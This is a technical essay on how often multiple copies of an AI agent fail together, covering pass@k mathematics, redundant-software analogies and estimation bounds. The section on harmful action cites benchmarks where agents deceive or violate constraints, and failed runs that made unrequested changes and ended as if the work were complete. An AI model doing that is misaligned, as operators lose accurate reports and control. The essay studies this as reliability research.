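The type of business explains little of this variation. Differences between the benchmark's five business areas account for at most 7% of the variance in Claude Opus 5's success probabilities and at most 8% in GPT-5.4's, even though Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs on the retail tasks and 50% on the hotel and travel bookings. Most of the variation is between individual tasks within an area, so an operator could not avoid many joint failures just by keeping the agent out of its worst area.

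Two features of the test affect the correlation. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures, so an outage that hit every run of one task would make that task look harder than it is. The test also uses another language model to play the customer, and its wording varies from run to run, so each task's p is an average over different conversations. Deployed copies that all received the same messages would share the wording as well as the task. By Jensen's inequality again, sharing the wording can only raise the joint failure rate or leave it unchanged.

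### The same mathematics in redundant software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification without communicating, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently, and *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they generally don't.

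Their model starts from a population of all the programs that teams might write to the specification. For each possible input x, θ(x) is the share of this population that fails on x. Two independently chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)^2. Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the chance that both fail is

E[θ^2] = E[θ]^2 + Var(θ).

This is the formula for two runs of an agent, with θ in place of q. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically all inputs. They stress that failures can be rare without being independent, since the variance of θ determines how far they depart from independence.

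*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time. They both fail 0.37% of the time, over a hundred times as often, because nearly all the failures come from two inputs that most of the programs get wrong.

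The two settings differ in what is random.

| | Redundant software | Copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies for a given item | which program a team happens to write | how a run of the same agent happens to go |
| Failure probability of the item | share of possible programs that fail on it | share of possible runs that fail on it |
| Source of items | inputs that occur in use | test tasks or deployed situations |

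A finished program normally gives the same result every time it gets the same input. An engineer chooses a few programs once and then depends on those particular ones, which might fail together more or less often than the average, E[q^k]. For example, two programs that fail on entirely different inputs would never fail together. An agent makes a new random draw in every run, so E[q^k] applies directly to the agent a company has.

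Extra copies of an agent help only because their outputs vary randomly. Copies of a deterministic program all fail on the same inputs, which is the case ρ = 1.

In one hypothetical case that Eckhardt and Lee worked out, the average program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of 5 programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it would take 17. There is also a limit to how much adding programs can reduce failures. By the law of large numbers, the majority in a very large vote is wrong on every input where θ is above one half. On these inputs, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program. The same limit applies to agents on items with q above one half, which almost certainly include the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed 20 times.

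### Experiments on shared failures

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of N-version programming in 1986. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same program, and the versions were run on a million test inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting still helped, and systems of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some were less reliable than some single programs.

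In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, which describes a simplified missile-interception system, and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the overlap in failures.

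Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs drew the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. A majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The published totals are almost exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 would then contain at least two of the 18, and the average number of failures per group would be 131. Since 18 is fewer than half of 48, a vote of all 48 programs would correct this mistake. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ on these inputs is about 0.38, below the one half at which larger votes stop helping.

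Programs written by a single model tend to fail together more than programs written by different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. They compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if failures were independent. Voting achieved 24% of the expected improvement with five programs from the same model, and 44% with programs from at least two models. Varying the prompts made little difference.

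Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. The number of failures shared by two programs was on average 2.0 standard deviations above what would be expected if they failed independently on ordinary inputs, and 3.4 above on edge cases. Part of this increase is an artefact, because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and this kind of score grows with the number of tests.

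These experiments compare finished programs, whereas *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) compares agents at work. In its main experiment, two agents based on the same Mistral model handled 6,000 missions, with the first passing its work to the second. A fixed set of rules determined whether each agent had failed. The first agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time.

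In a handoff, a mistake by the first agent can cause the second to fail, so it isn't a clean test of copies that work separately. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that received the same mission and never saw each other's work. When two of these agents used the same model, both failed on about 84% of the missions where at least one failed. Passing on mistakes may have added to the 90% figure, but shared difficulty is enough to produce most of it.

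Replacing one agent with a different model reduced the association but did not eliminate it. In the handoff, an agent from another company and its Mistral partner both failed on 33.1% of missions, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. So most of the overlap came from missions that were hard for both models, and a smaller part came from using the same model. Once the models were different, the choice of company made no consistent difference.

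Beaumaster and Schrater's results suggest that copies of more accurate models may share more of their remaining errors. In simulated team tasks, three copies of a model each had to infer something about a teammate, such as which convention the teammate was following in a card game. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, and all three copies were wrong 16% and 9% of the time, respectively. If the copies' errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 3.4% and 0.15% of the time. When one copy is wrong, the other two are also wrong about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini and about four times in five for Claude Opus 5.5.

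We would expect part of this pattern whenever a model improves by fixing its occasional mistakes and not its consistent ones. An item that every copy gets wrong adds as much to the joint failure rate as to the average failure rate. Items that a copy gets wrong one time in ten add a lot to the average but almost nothing to the joint rate, so fixing them lowers the average without making the copies much less likely to fail together. But the comparison covers two companies' models and one set of tasks, so it doesn't show that models always improve this way.

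### Inability and harmful action

In most of these experiments, an agent fails when it does not do what the task requires. Many copies fail together on items where p is near 0, usually because the task is too hard for the agent. But people also worry about copies that do something harmful, such as deleting records or deceiving a customer. If p is instead the probability that a copy does the harmful thing, many copies fail together on items where p is near 1.

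Let h be the probability that a single run in a given situation commits a particular harmful act. If k copies run independently in that situation, they all commit the act with probability h^k. The average over situations is E[h^k], and for large k only situations with h near 1 contribute much to it. The chance that at least one copy commits the act, averaged the same way, is 1 − E[(1 − h)^k]. As k grows, this approaches the fraction of situations where h is above 0.

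Suppose agent C has h = 0.01 in every situation, while agent D has h = 1 in one situation out of a hundred and h = 0 in the others.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of harmful acts | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of 100 copies acts | 63.4% | 1% |
| All 100 copies act | practically 0% | 1% |

Agent C is more dangerous if a single harmful act, such as leaking a password, is enough to cause a disaster, while agent D is more dangerous if the disaster requires many copies to act together.

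A safety evaluator might run each situation many times and plot the share of situations in which at least one of k runs was harmful, which is a pass@k curve with the harmful act counted as a success. At k = 100, a situation with h = 0.05 counts for 99.4% as much as one with h = 1. The right-hand end of the curve therefore measures how many situations ever lead to the act, but not how many would lead the whole fleet to commit it. Converting the curve into E[h^k] would cause the rounding problem described earlier, so it is better to count the situations in which all the runs were harmful, which gives the pass^k estimate for the harmful act.

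Published misconduct rates often aren't enough to estimate how h, the probability of a harmful run, varies between scenarios. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested models in 16 scenarios, with 400 runs in total, and defined the misalignment rate as the share of runs that end in an act from a list of harmful ones. Pooled over scenarios, this rate estimates E[h]. Estimating how h varies would require the number of harmful runs in each scenario.

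*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports misconduct rates for each of its 40 scenarios, and they differ widely. The rate was 25% in a scenario about allocating healthcare resources and 83% in one about an educational assistant. But each rate combines twelve models and two versions of the instructions. The 83% represents 20 of 24 combinations, which could mean that 20 combinations misbehave every time or that all 24 usually do. Copies of a single model would act alike much more reliably in the first case.

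Inability and harm can also occur in the same run. Li and colleagues found that 43% of almost 80,000 failed runs by 12 models had left a change in the company's records that the task did not call for. About 85% of the failed runs ended as if the work were complete, so an operator could easily miss them. If a grader fails every run that contains a given harmful act, h cannot exceed q on any item, so E[h^k] cannot exceed 1 − pass@k. The chance that 20 copies of Claude Opus 5 all make unwanted changes on a random task from this benchmark is therefore at most about 21%. The true figure may be far lower, because copies can also fail by leaving out a required step.

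## What a limited number of runs can determine

The joint failure rates in the previous section stop at 20 copies because Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task. A company with 1,000 copies needs the rate at k = 1,000, but few evaluators can run each item 1,000 times. How well they can estimate that rate from fewer runs depends on both the number of runs per item and the number of items, and more of one does not make up for too few of the other.

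### Why n runs give only n moments

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent n times on each of infinitely many items, and so knows the exact share of items with 0 successes, 1 success, and so on up to n. If runs are independent, the order of successes within an item adds no information, so these shares contain all the information from the runs about the distribution of per-item success probabilities.

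Each share depends only on the first n moments, and together the shares determine those moments. Two populations of items with the same first n moments therefore have the same shares, so testing more items with n runs each cannot tell them apart.

Such pairs exist for every n, and their joint failure rates differ at every k above n. We can build one from the failure probabilities j/(n+1) for j = 0, 1, …, n+1, giving each the weight C(n+1, j)/2^n. The values with even j form one population and those with odd j the other. The difference between a function's averages over the two populations is, apart from the sign and a factor of 2^n, the function's (n+1)-th difference, which is the result of subtracting neighbouring values n + 1 times in a row. Each round of subtraction lowers a polynomial's degree by one, so the (n+1)-th difference is zero for any polynomial of degree n or less, and the first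 n moments agree. For k above n, the function q^k has a positive (n+1)-th derivative, so its (n+1)-th difference is positive and the joint failure rates differ. For n = 1, this construction gives agents A and B from earlier, which one run per item cannot distinguish.

Singh and Singh prove the theorem with a different construction and show how much two such populations can differ. In one population, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the other it takes only a limited number of values. With 64 runs per item, both populations give the same distribution of success counts. But the joint failure rate in the first is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law for large k, while in the second it eventually falls exponentially.

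### The range of joint failure rates after two runs

Suppose the evaluator runs every item twice and finds E[q] = 0.1 and E[q^2] = 0.05, so pass@1 is 90% and pass@2 is 95%. Both of the following populations fit these values.

| | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | q = 0.5 on 20% of items, 0 on the rest | q = 1 on 4.7% of items, 0.056 on the rest |
| Both runs succeed | 85% | 85% |
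| One run succeeds | 10% | 10% |
| Both runs fail | 5% | 5% |
| 20 copies all fail | 0.00002% | 4.7% |

In population X, the agent has a 50% chance of solving each difficult item. In population Y, the agent can never solve some items, so extra copies don't help with those. The joint failure rate for 20 copies, meaning the rate at which all 20 fail, is about 2 in 10 million in X and almost 1 in 20 in Y.

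Among all populations with these moments, X has the lowest joint failure rate and Y has the highest. Both bounds follow from Jensen's inequality after a change of weights. Here μ denotes E[q] and ν denotes E[q^2].

For the lower bound, pick items with probability proportional to q, so that items on which the agent fails often come up more often. Under this weighting the mean of q is ν/μ, and E[q^k] equals μ times the mean of q^(k−1). By Jensen's inequality, that mean is at least (ν/μ)^(k−1), so

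E[q^k] ≥ μ (ν/μ)^(k−1).

The two sides are equal when every item has either q = 0 or q = ν/μ, which is 0.5 here.

For the upper bound, pick items with probability proportional to 1 − q. The mean of q becomes b = (μ − ν)/(1 − μ). Since 1 − q^k = (1 − q)(1 + q + … + q^(k−1)), the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 1 − μ times the mean of the sum in the second bracket. That sum is convex in q, so its mean is at least its value at b, and

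E[q^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)(1 + b + … + b^(k−1)).

Equality holds here when every item has q = 1 or q = b. As k grows, the bound falls towards (ν − μ^2)/(1 − 2μ + ν), the largest share of impossible items consistent with the two moments. In the example, this limit is 0.04/0.85, or 4.7%.

Every rate between the bounds is possible too, because a mixture of X and Y in any proportion has the same two moments.

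*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) derives the k = 3 bounds to predict the accuracy of majority votes on questions with two possible answers. The same two shapes of population appear at the extremes. Under Liu's formulas, the uncertainty grows as the vote includes more runs than were measured per question. If a single run is right half the time and the correlation between runs is 0.2, two runs per question determine the accuracy of a three-run vote to within a range of 8 percentage points, but the range for a very large vote is 80 points wide.

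Two runs per item are sometimes enough to estimate the distribution of success probabilities closely. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) give the example of flipping each of many coins twice and getting two heads from about a quarter of them and two tails from another quarter. The average coin must then be fair, and the variance across coins must be almost 0, so nearly all the coins are nearly fair. They found something close to this in Norwegian records of dog litters, where the first two moments of the chance that a puppy is male were 0.497 and 0.249, almost exactly what we would expect if every litter had the same even odds. Benchmark items vary far more in difficulty than dog litters do in sex ratio, so an evaluator can't count on two runs being enough.

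### What further runs add

A third run per item adds the third moment. Suppose all three runs fail on 3.5% of the items in the example, between X's 2.5% and Y's 4.7%. The possible rates for 20 copies are then as follows.

| Runs per item | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1^20, practically 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.00002% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.012% | 2.9% |

After two runs, the highest rate is about 250,000 times the lowest. After three, it is about 245 times the lowest.

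The general method bounds the joint failure rate using polynomials. An evaluator who knows n moments knows the average of every polynomial in q of degree n or less. If one of these polynomials lies above q^k everywhere between 0 and 1, its average is an upper bound on the joint failure rate. The average of one that lies below q^k is a lower bound. The polynomials that give the best bounds touch q^k at a few points, and a population whose items all have those values of q attains the bound. For even n, Singh and Singh use n/2 + 1 points, including q = 1 for the upper bound and q = 0 for the lower.

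The bounds are tighter when a polynomial of degree n approximates q^k more closely. If we write q as the squared cosine of an angle, q^k becomes a sum of cosines with binomial coefficients, and cutting the sum off after n cosines leaves a polynomial of degree n in q. Its error is at most the probability that the number of heads in 2k fair coin tosses differs from k by more than n. This difference is typically about √(k/2), so the first n moments almost determine the joint failure rate when k is well below n^2, but may leave it largely undetermined when k is well above n^2.

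For 20 runs per item, this puts the joint failure rate of 40 copies within 0.0003 percentage points and that of 100 copies within about 0.4 points. For 1,000 copies the margin is 36 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. Even for 100 copies, a precise estimate takes a very large number of items. The polynomial estimates the rate by multiplying the share of items at each success count by a weight, which multiplies the sampling error in that share by the same factor. Some of the weights exceed 1,000 for 100 copies, while all are below 10 for 40 copies.

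Singh and Singh tested the bounds on public data from Meta's Llama 3 models, which had attempted each problem 10,000 times. They treated the observed success rates as the true values of p and calculated what an evaluator with unlimited items but only 16 or 64 runs per item could conclude about 1,000 runs.

| Problems and model | Rate at which 1,000 runs all fail | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs |
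|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics), 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), 70B model | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

On GSM8K, almost all of the joint failure comes from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so 64 exact moments isolate the hard problem almost perfectly.

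The easy items also affect the width of the range. In a synthetic test, Singh and Singh kept nine hard items fixed and changed only the success probabilities of 119 easy ones. With 64 runs per item, the relative width was about 1 in 10,000 when the easy items had p spread between 0.2 and 0.825, and less than 1 in 10^20 when they were all between 0.45 and 0.6. The moments describe easy and hard items together, so widely scattered easy items make the hard ones more difficult to isolate.

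All these ranges assume that the evaluator knows the shares of items exactly. Singh and Singh also give a cruder bound that holds for a real benchmark with a limited number of items. If Q is the joint failure rate for n runs, the rate for any larger k lies between Q^(k/n) and Q. The upper limit holds because extra copies can't raise the joint failure rate, and the lower limit again follows from Jensen's inequality. For Claude Opus 5 on the office tasks, Li and colleagues' 95% interval for Q at 20 runs is 17% to 25%. The joint failure rate for 100 copies could be anywhere from 0.17^5, or about 0.01%, to 25%. A method that used all the success counts could narrow this range, but Singh and Singh leave the finite-sample version of that method to future work.

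### How accurately the item distribution itself can be recovered

An evaluator may want to estimate the whole item distribution, for instance to read off Cover@τ at several thresholds. Tian and colleagues measure the error of such an estimate by the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread along the line from 0 to 1, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. It is also the area between the two Cover@τ curves. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a population with p = 0.5 for every item. An estimate that puts every item at 0.45 is off by 0.05, while one that puts half the items at 0 and half at 1 is off by 0.5.

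Tian and colleagues prove that no method using n runs per item can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n), however many items there are. The average is over repetitions of the whole experiment.

Populations X and Y, which are 0.136 apart, illustrate the proof. With two runs per item, both produce the same distribution of data, so any method's estimates also have the same distribution for both. By the triangle inequality, the distance from an estimate to X plus its distance to Y is at least 0.136, so the average error must be at least 0.068 for at least one of them. For every n, Tian and colleagues use a pair of populations that share their first n moments and are more than 1/(2n) apart. By the same argument, the average error with n runs per item must be more than 1/(4n) for at least one population in the pair, which is 0.0125 for 20 runs.

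Any two populations with the same first n moments are at most π/n apart in Wasserstein distance. This distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the average of any function with a slope of at most 1. A polynomial of degree n can approximate any such function to within π/(2n). The polynomial has the same average in both populations, so the function's averages differ by at most twice that error. With unlimited items, an evaluator can therefore find a distribution that matches the measured moments and be sure that its error is at most π/n.

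With a limited number of items, high moments are hard to estimate accurately enough. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) notes that recovering a distribution from its first n moments with an error of order 1/n requires the ordinary moments to be accurate to about 1 part in 2^n. Matching all n moments works only while the number of runs per item is at most of order log N, where N is the number of items.

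Vinayak and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood, which picks the item distribution that makes the observed success counts most probable. Its error is of order 1/n while n is at most of order log N. For larger n, up to a limit that grows with N, the error is of order 1/√(n log N). No method can reduce the error by more than a constant factor in either range. Musco and colleagues later extended the range of n for which the maximum likelihood result holds. If the evaluator instead uses the observed rates c/n as the values of p, the error is of order 1/√n even with unlimited items. These results omit constant factors, so they do not give a numerical error for a case such as 507 items with 20 runs each.

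Han, Jiao and Weissman (2018), in *Local moment matching*, study the related problem of estimating an unknown set of frequencies and propose another way to avoid the high moments. They divide the range of possible frequencies into short blocks and match moments within each. Vinayak and colleagues expect maximum likelihood to do better in practice, because the block method needs a lot of tuning.

These methods can recover the general shape of a distribution from few observations. Tian and colleagues studied 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records and its own probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late. The distribution they estimated from only 6 or 10 records per flight was very close to the one they got from all the records.

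An estimate can be close in Wasserstein distance and still be badly wrong about how often many copies fail together. Suppose an agent always fails (q = 1) on 1% of items and never fails on the rest, and an estimate puts that 1% at q = 0.9. The Wasserstein error is only 0.001, while no method can guarantee an error as small as 0.0125 with 20 runs. The true joint failure rate for 100 copies is 1%, but the estimate gives 0.01 × 0.9^100, which is less than one in a million.

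On the interval from 0 to 1, q^k is steepest at q = 1, where its slope is k, so a Wasserstein error of w can change the joint failure rate by as much as k × w. With an error of 0.0125, this bound reaches 1 at 80 copies and no longer rules out any failure rate. For k up to the number of runs per item, the evaluator can avoid this problem by estimating the joint failure rate directly from the counts.

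### What 20 failures in a row say about one item

At 95% confidence, an item with no successes in 20 runs may still have a success probability p of up to about 14%, because the chance of 20 failures in a row, (1 − p)^20, is 5% when p is about 0.14. At that p, five runs would have a roughly even chance of producing at least one success.

The 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 always failed cannot all have a success probability of p = 0.14. For every task with p = 0.14 that the model fails in all 20 runs, we would expect about 19 others with the same p that it solves at least once. Only 160 tasks had mixed results, so at most about 8 of the 106 could have p = 0.14.

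A smaller p is much harder to rule out. Suppose about 130 of the 507 tasks have p = 0.01. We would expect 106 of these to have no successes in 20 runs and the other 24 to have one or, rarely, two. Li and colleagues' totals are compatible with this, because the 24 could easily be among the 160 tasks with mixed results, but they are also compatible with the 106 tasks being truly impossible. The chance that 1,000 copies would all fail on a random task is about 1 in 100,000 in the first case and 21% in the second.

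### Situations missing from the benchmark

More runs don't show how an agent performs in kinds of situations that the benchmark lacks. Suppose the benchmark's 507 items are a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, and one kind makes up a share s of those situations. The chance that no item is of this kind is (1 − s)^507, which is 5% when s is about 0.6%. A kind missing from the benchmark could therefore still make up as much as about 0.6% of cases, at 95% confidence. If every copy of the agent fails in such cases, the true joint failure rate is up to about 0.6 percentage points higher than the rate on the situations the benchmark covers, however many copies there are.

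A situation that occurs once in 10,000 cases would be absent from a 507-item benchmark 95% of the time. The evaluator would need about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Yet a company that handles a million cases would encounter it about 100 times.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose which of the two kinds of uncertainty to reduce. Li and colleagues used 10,140 runs per model. The table shows three ways to divide that number of runs, with both limits at 95% confidence.

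| Items | Runs per item | Highest p if every run fails | Largest share of cases an absent kind could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,140 | 1 | 95% | 0.03% |
| 507 | 20 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 39 | 260 | 1.1% | 7.4% |

Evaluators who are mainly concerned about rare situations should spread their runs over many items, although with only one run per item they learn nothing about how the success probability p varies across items. To find out whether a thousand copies of a model would fail together on familiar kinds of task, they need more runs on each item.

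### Newly solved items as unseen species

A more modest goal is to predict how many unsolved items the agent will solve at least once in further runs. Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. I. J. Good and George Toulmin later improved Fisher's answer to an alternating sum, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

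*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) covers a version of the unseen-species problem that fits repeated runs. Each species appears in each trapping period with its own probability, independently of the rest. In a benchmark, each species is an item, a trapping period is one run of the agent on every item, and an item appears when the run solves it.

Suppose the evaluator has made n runs per item and plans tn more. For an item with small p, the number of successes in n runs roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, so exactly i successes have probability e^(−λ) λ^i / i!. The chance of no success in the old runs and at least one in the new runs is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the second exponential as a power series gives t times the probability of one success, minus t^2 times the probability of two, plus t^3 times the probability of three,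 and so on. If Φ_i is the number of items with exactly i successes, the forecast is therefore

new items solved ≈ t Φ_1 − t^2 Φ_2 + t^3 Φ_3 − …

The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the item distribution. The method works well on species data for t up to 1, meaning at most as many new runs as old ones. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) proves that no other estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error less than half that of this method in this range.

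The Poisson approximation fails for items with a large p, which are common in benchmarks. With n = 20 and t = 1, each item that the agent solved in all 20 runs adds −1 to the forecast. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks in all 20 runs, which would lower its forecast by 241, although an item that the agent has already solved cannot affect the number of newly solved ones.

The original formula fails beyond t = 1 because the weights t^i grow exponentially with i. At t = 2, an item with ten successes changes the forecast by 1,024. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce these weights by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, which multiplies the i-th term by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as i grows. This also removes most of the problem with easy items.

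With smoothing, forecasts can reach a t proportional to the logarithm of the amount of data, and Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better for every distribution. Doubling t at the same relative accuracy therefore requires roughly squaring the number of observations. In the version with trapping periods, part of their bound on the relative error depends only on the number of periods, so adding items to the benchmark doesn't reduce it. An evaluator with 20 runs per item might reasonably forecast the results of 40 runs, but not of 1,000.

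Without further assumptions, it is also impossible to estimate how many items the agent would eventually solve. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that any number of species could be too rare to have appeared so far. Similarly, no finite number of runs can separate items with p = 0 from items with an extremely small p, so the level at which the joint failure rate stops falling remains unknown.

Forecasting pass@k at larger k requires an assumption about how success probabilities are distributed among the hardest items. Eriksson, like earlier authors, assumes a power law, while *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a model of how difficulty varies across problems.

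## Power-law pass@k curves and the hardest items

The chance that k independent runs all fail on an item with success probability p is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each further run multiplies it by 1 − p. But the average of this chance over a benchmark's items often falls only as a power of k, such as k^(−0.3). At p = 0.1, going from 100 runs to 200 divides the chance that all of them fail by almost 38,000, while k^(−0.3) drops by only 19%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked where the power law comes from in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

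They reanalysed two sets of results from 2024. In one, models from the Pythia family had attempted 128 competition problems from MATH. In the other, researchers had repeatedly tried to get past several models' safeguards with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, counting an attempt as a success if the safeguards failed. For most models the average followed a power law, while the curve for each problem or request was exponential. These models are weak by current standards, and their highest success rates on any item were often only 1% to 10%, but the explanation doesn't depend on the models.

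An invented benchmark shows how both kinds of curve can occur together. Half of its items have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. A hundred runs are almost certain to solve any item in the first group, and a thousand runs are almost certain to solve any item in the second. Each tenfold increase in k therefore solves about half of the remaining items. The chance that all runs fail on a random item is 33% for 100 runs, 16% for 1,000 and 8% for 10,000. Because this chance roughly halves whenever k grows tenfold, it follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, since 10^(−0.3) is about one half.

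### Deriving the exponent

Suppose the item distribution has a density f(p) that behaves like C p^(b−1) near p = 0, where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k

1 − pass@k ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b),

and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this, and both Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, and Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give shorter derivations.

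The joint failure rate is an integral over the item distribution:

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1.

Below a small enough cut-off δ, f(p) is close to C p^(b−1). The items above δ contribute at most (1 − δ)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k and becomes negligible compared with any power of k. That leaves the integral from 0 to δ, where C p^(b−1) can replace f(p).

The next step replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp). The logarithm of (1 − p)^k is −kp − kp²/2 − …, so this drops the terms from kp²/2 onwards. The items that still affect the failure rate at large k have p of about 1/k, so kp² is also about 1/k and the error disappears as k grows.

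Now substitute u = kp, which is the number of successes we would expect in k runs. Then p = u/k and dp = du/k, so p^(b−1) dp becomes k^(−b) u^(b−1) du, and the integral becomes

C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du, for u from 0 to kδ.

Now k appears only in the factor k^(−b) and in the integral's upper limit. As k grows, the upper limit goes to infinity, and the integral from 0 to infinity is Γ(b) by definition.

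The formula has a simple reading. Integrating the density shows that the share of items with p below a small number x is (C/b) x^b. Since b Γ(b) = Γ(b + 1),

joint failure rate ≈ Γ(b + 1) × (share of items with p below 1/k).

When b is between 0 and 1, the factor Γ(b + 1) lies between 0.88 and 1, so the chance that 1,000 copies all fail on a random item is roughly the share of items with p below 1 in 1,000.

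A small exponent means that many items have very low p. If b is less than 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches 0. Any continuous density with a positive value at 0, such as the uniform distribution, gives b = 1. If b is greater than 1, the density falls to zero at p = 0. For a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the exponent is α. β shapes the density near p = 1 and changes only the constant factor in the power law, so an agent can improve greatly on easy items without any change in the exponent.

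### A worked example

The Beta(0.3, 1) distribution has the density 0.3 p^(−0.7), so C and b are both 0.3. Since Γ(0.3) is about 2.99, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.897 k^(−0.3). The table compares this rate with the exact one, and with the rate for an agent that has the same average success rate, 23%, but an equal p on every item.

| Runs (k) | Exact joint failure rate | Formula | Same p on every item |
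|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 89.7% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 4 in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 5.7% | practically 0 |

The share of items with p below x is x^0.3, so about a quarter of the items have p below 1 in 100 and about 6% below 1 in 10,000. As expected, these shares are close to the joint failure rates for 100 and 10,000 runs.

The formula is already accurate at k = 10 because this density is an exact power from 0 to 1. Real distributions have other shapes away from 0, so the power law may appear only at much larger k.

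An item with success probability p remains unsolved after n runs with probability (1 − p)^n, so the density of p among the unsolved items is proportional to p^(b−1) (1 − p)^n when n is large. Meir and colleagues point out that this is the Beta(b, n + 1) distribution, whose mean is close to b/n. In the example, after 100 copies have failed on an item, one more copy has a 0.3% chance of success, and another 100 copies would all fail with probability 81%.

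### From the curve back to the items

Inferring the hard-item tail from a published curve requires the converse of the theorem, which Schaeffer and colleagues also state. If the joint failure rate approaches A k^(−b) for large k, then the density near 0 must behave like (A/Γ(b)) p^(b−1), provided some conditions hold that are harder to meet than they look.

The premise requires the power law to hold for all large k, which is impossible on a benchmark with finitely many items. If the smallest p on the benchmark is above 0, the joint failure rate eventually falls exponentially, and if it is 0, the rate levels off at the share of impossible items. The premise can therefore only apply to a larger population from which the items come. A power law over a limited range of k also need not continue beyond it, as Singh and Singh's pair of populations in the previous section shows.

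If s = −ln(1 − p), then (1 − p)^k equals e^(−ks), and s is nearly equal to p when p is small. The joint failure rate is therefore the average of e^(−ks) over items, known as a Laplace transform. Tauberian theorems let us infer a distribution's behaviour from that of its Laplace transform. Jovan Karamata's Tauberian theorem implies that if the joint failure rate approaches A k^(−b) as k grows, the share of items with p below x approaches A x^b / Γ(b + 1) as x goes to 0. The distribution doesn't have to be smooth, because the share of items below x never falls as x rises.

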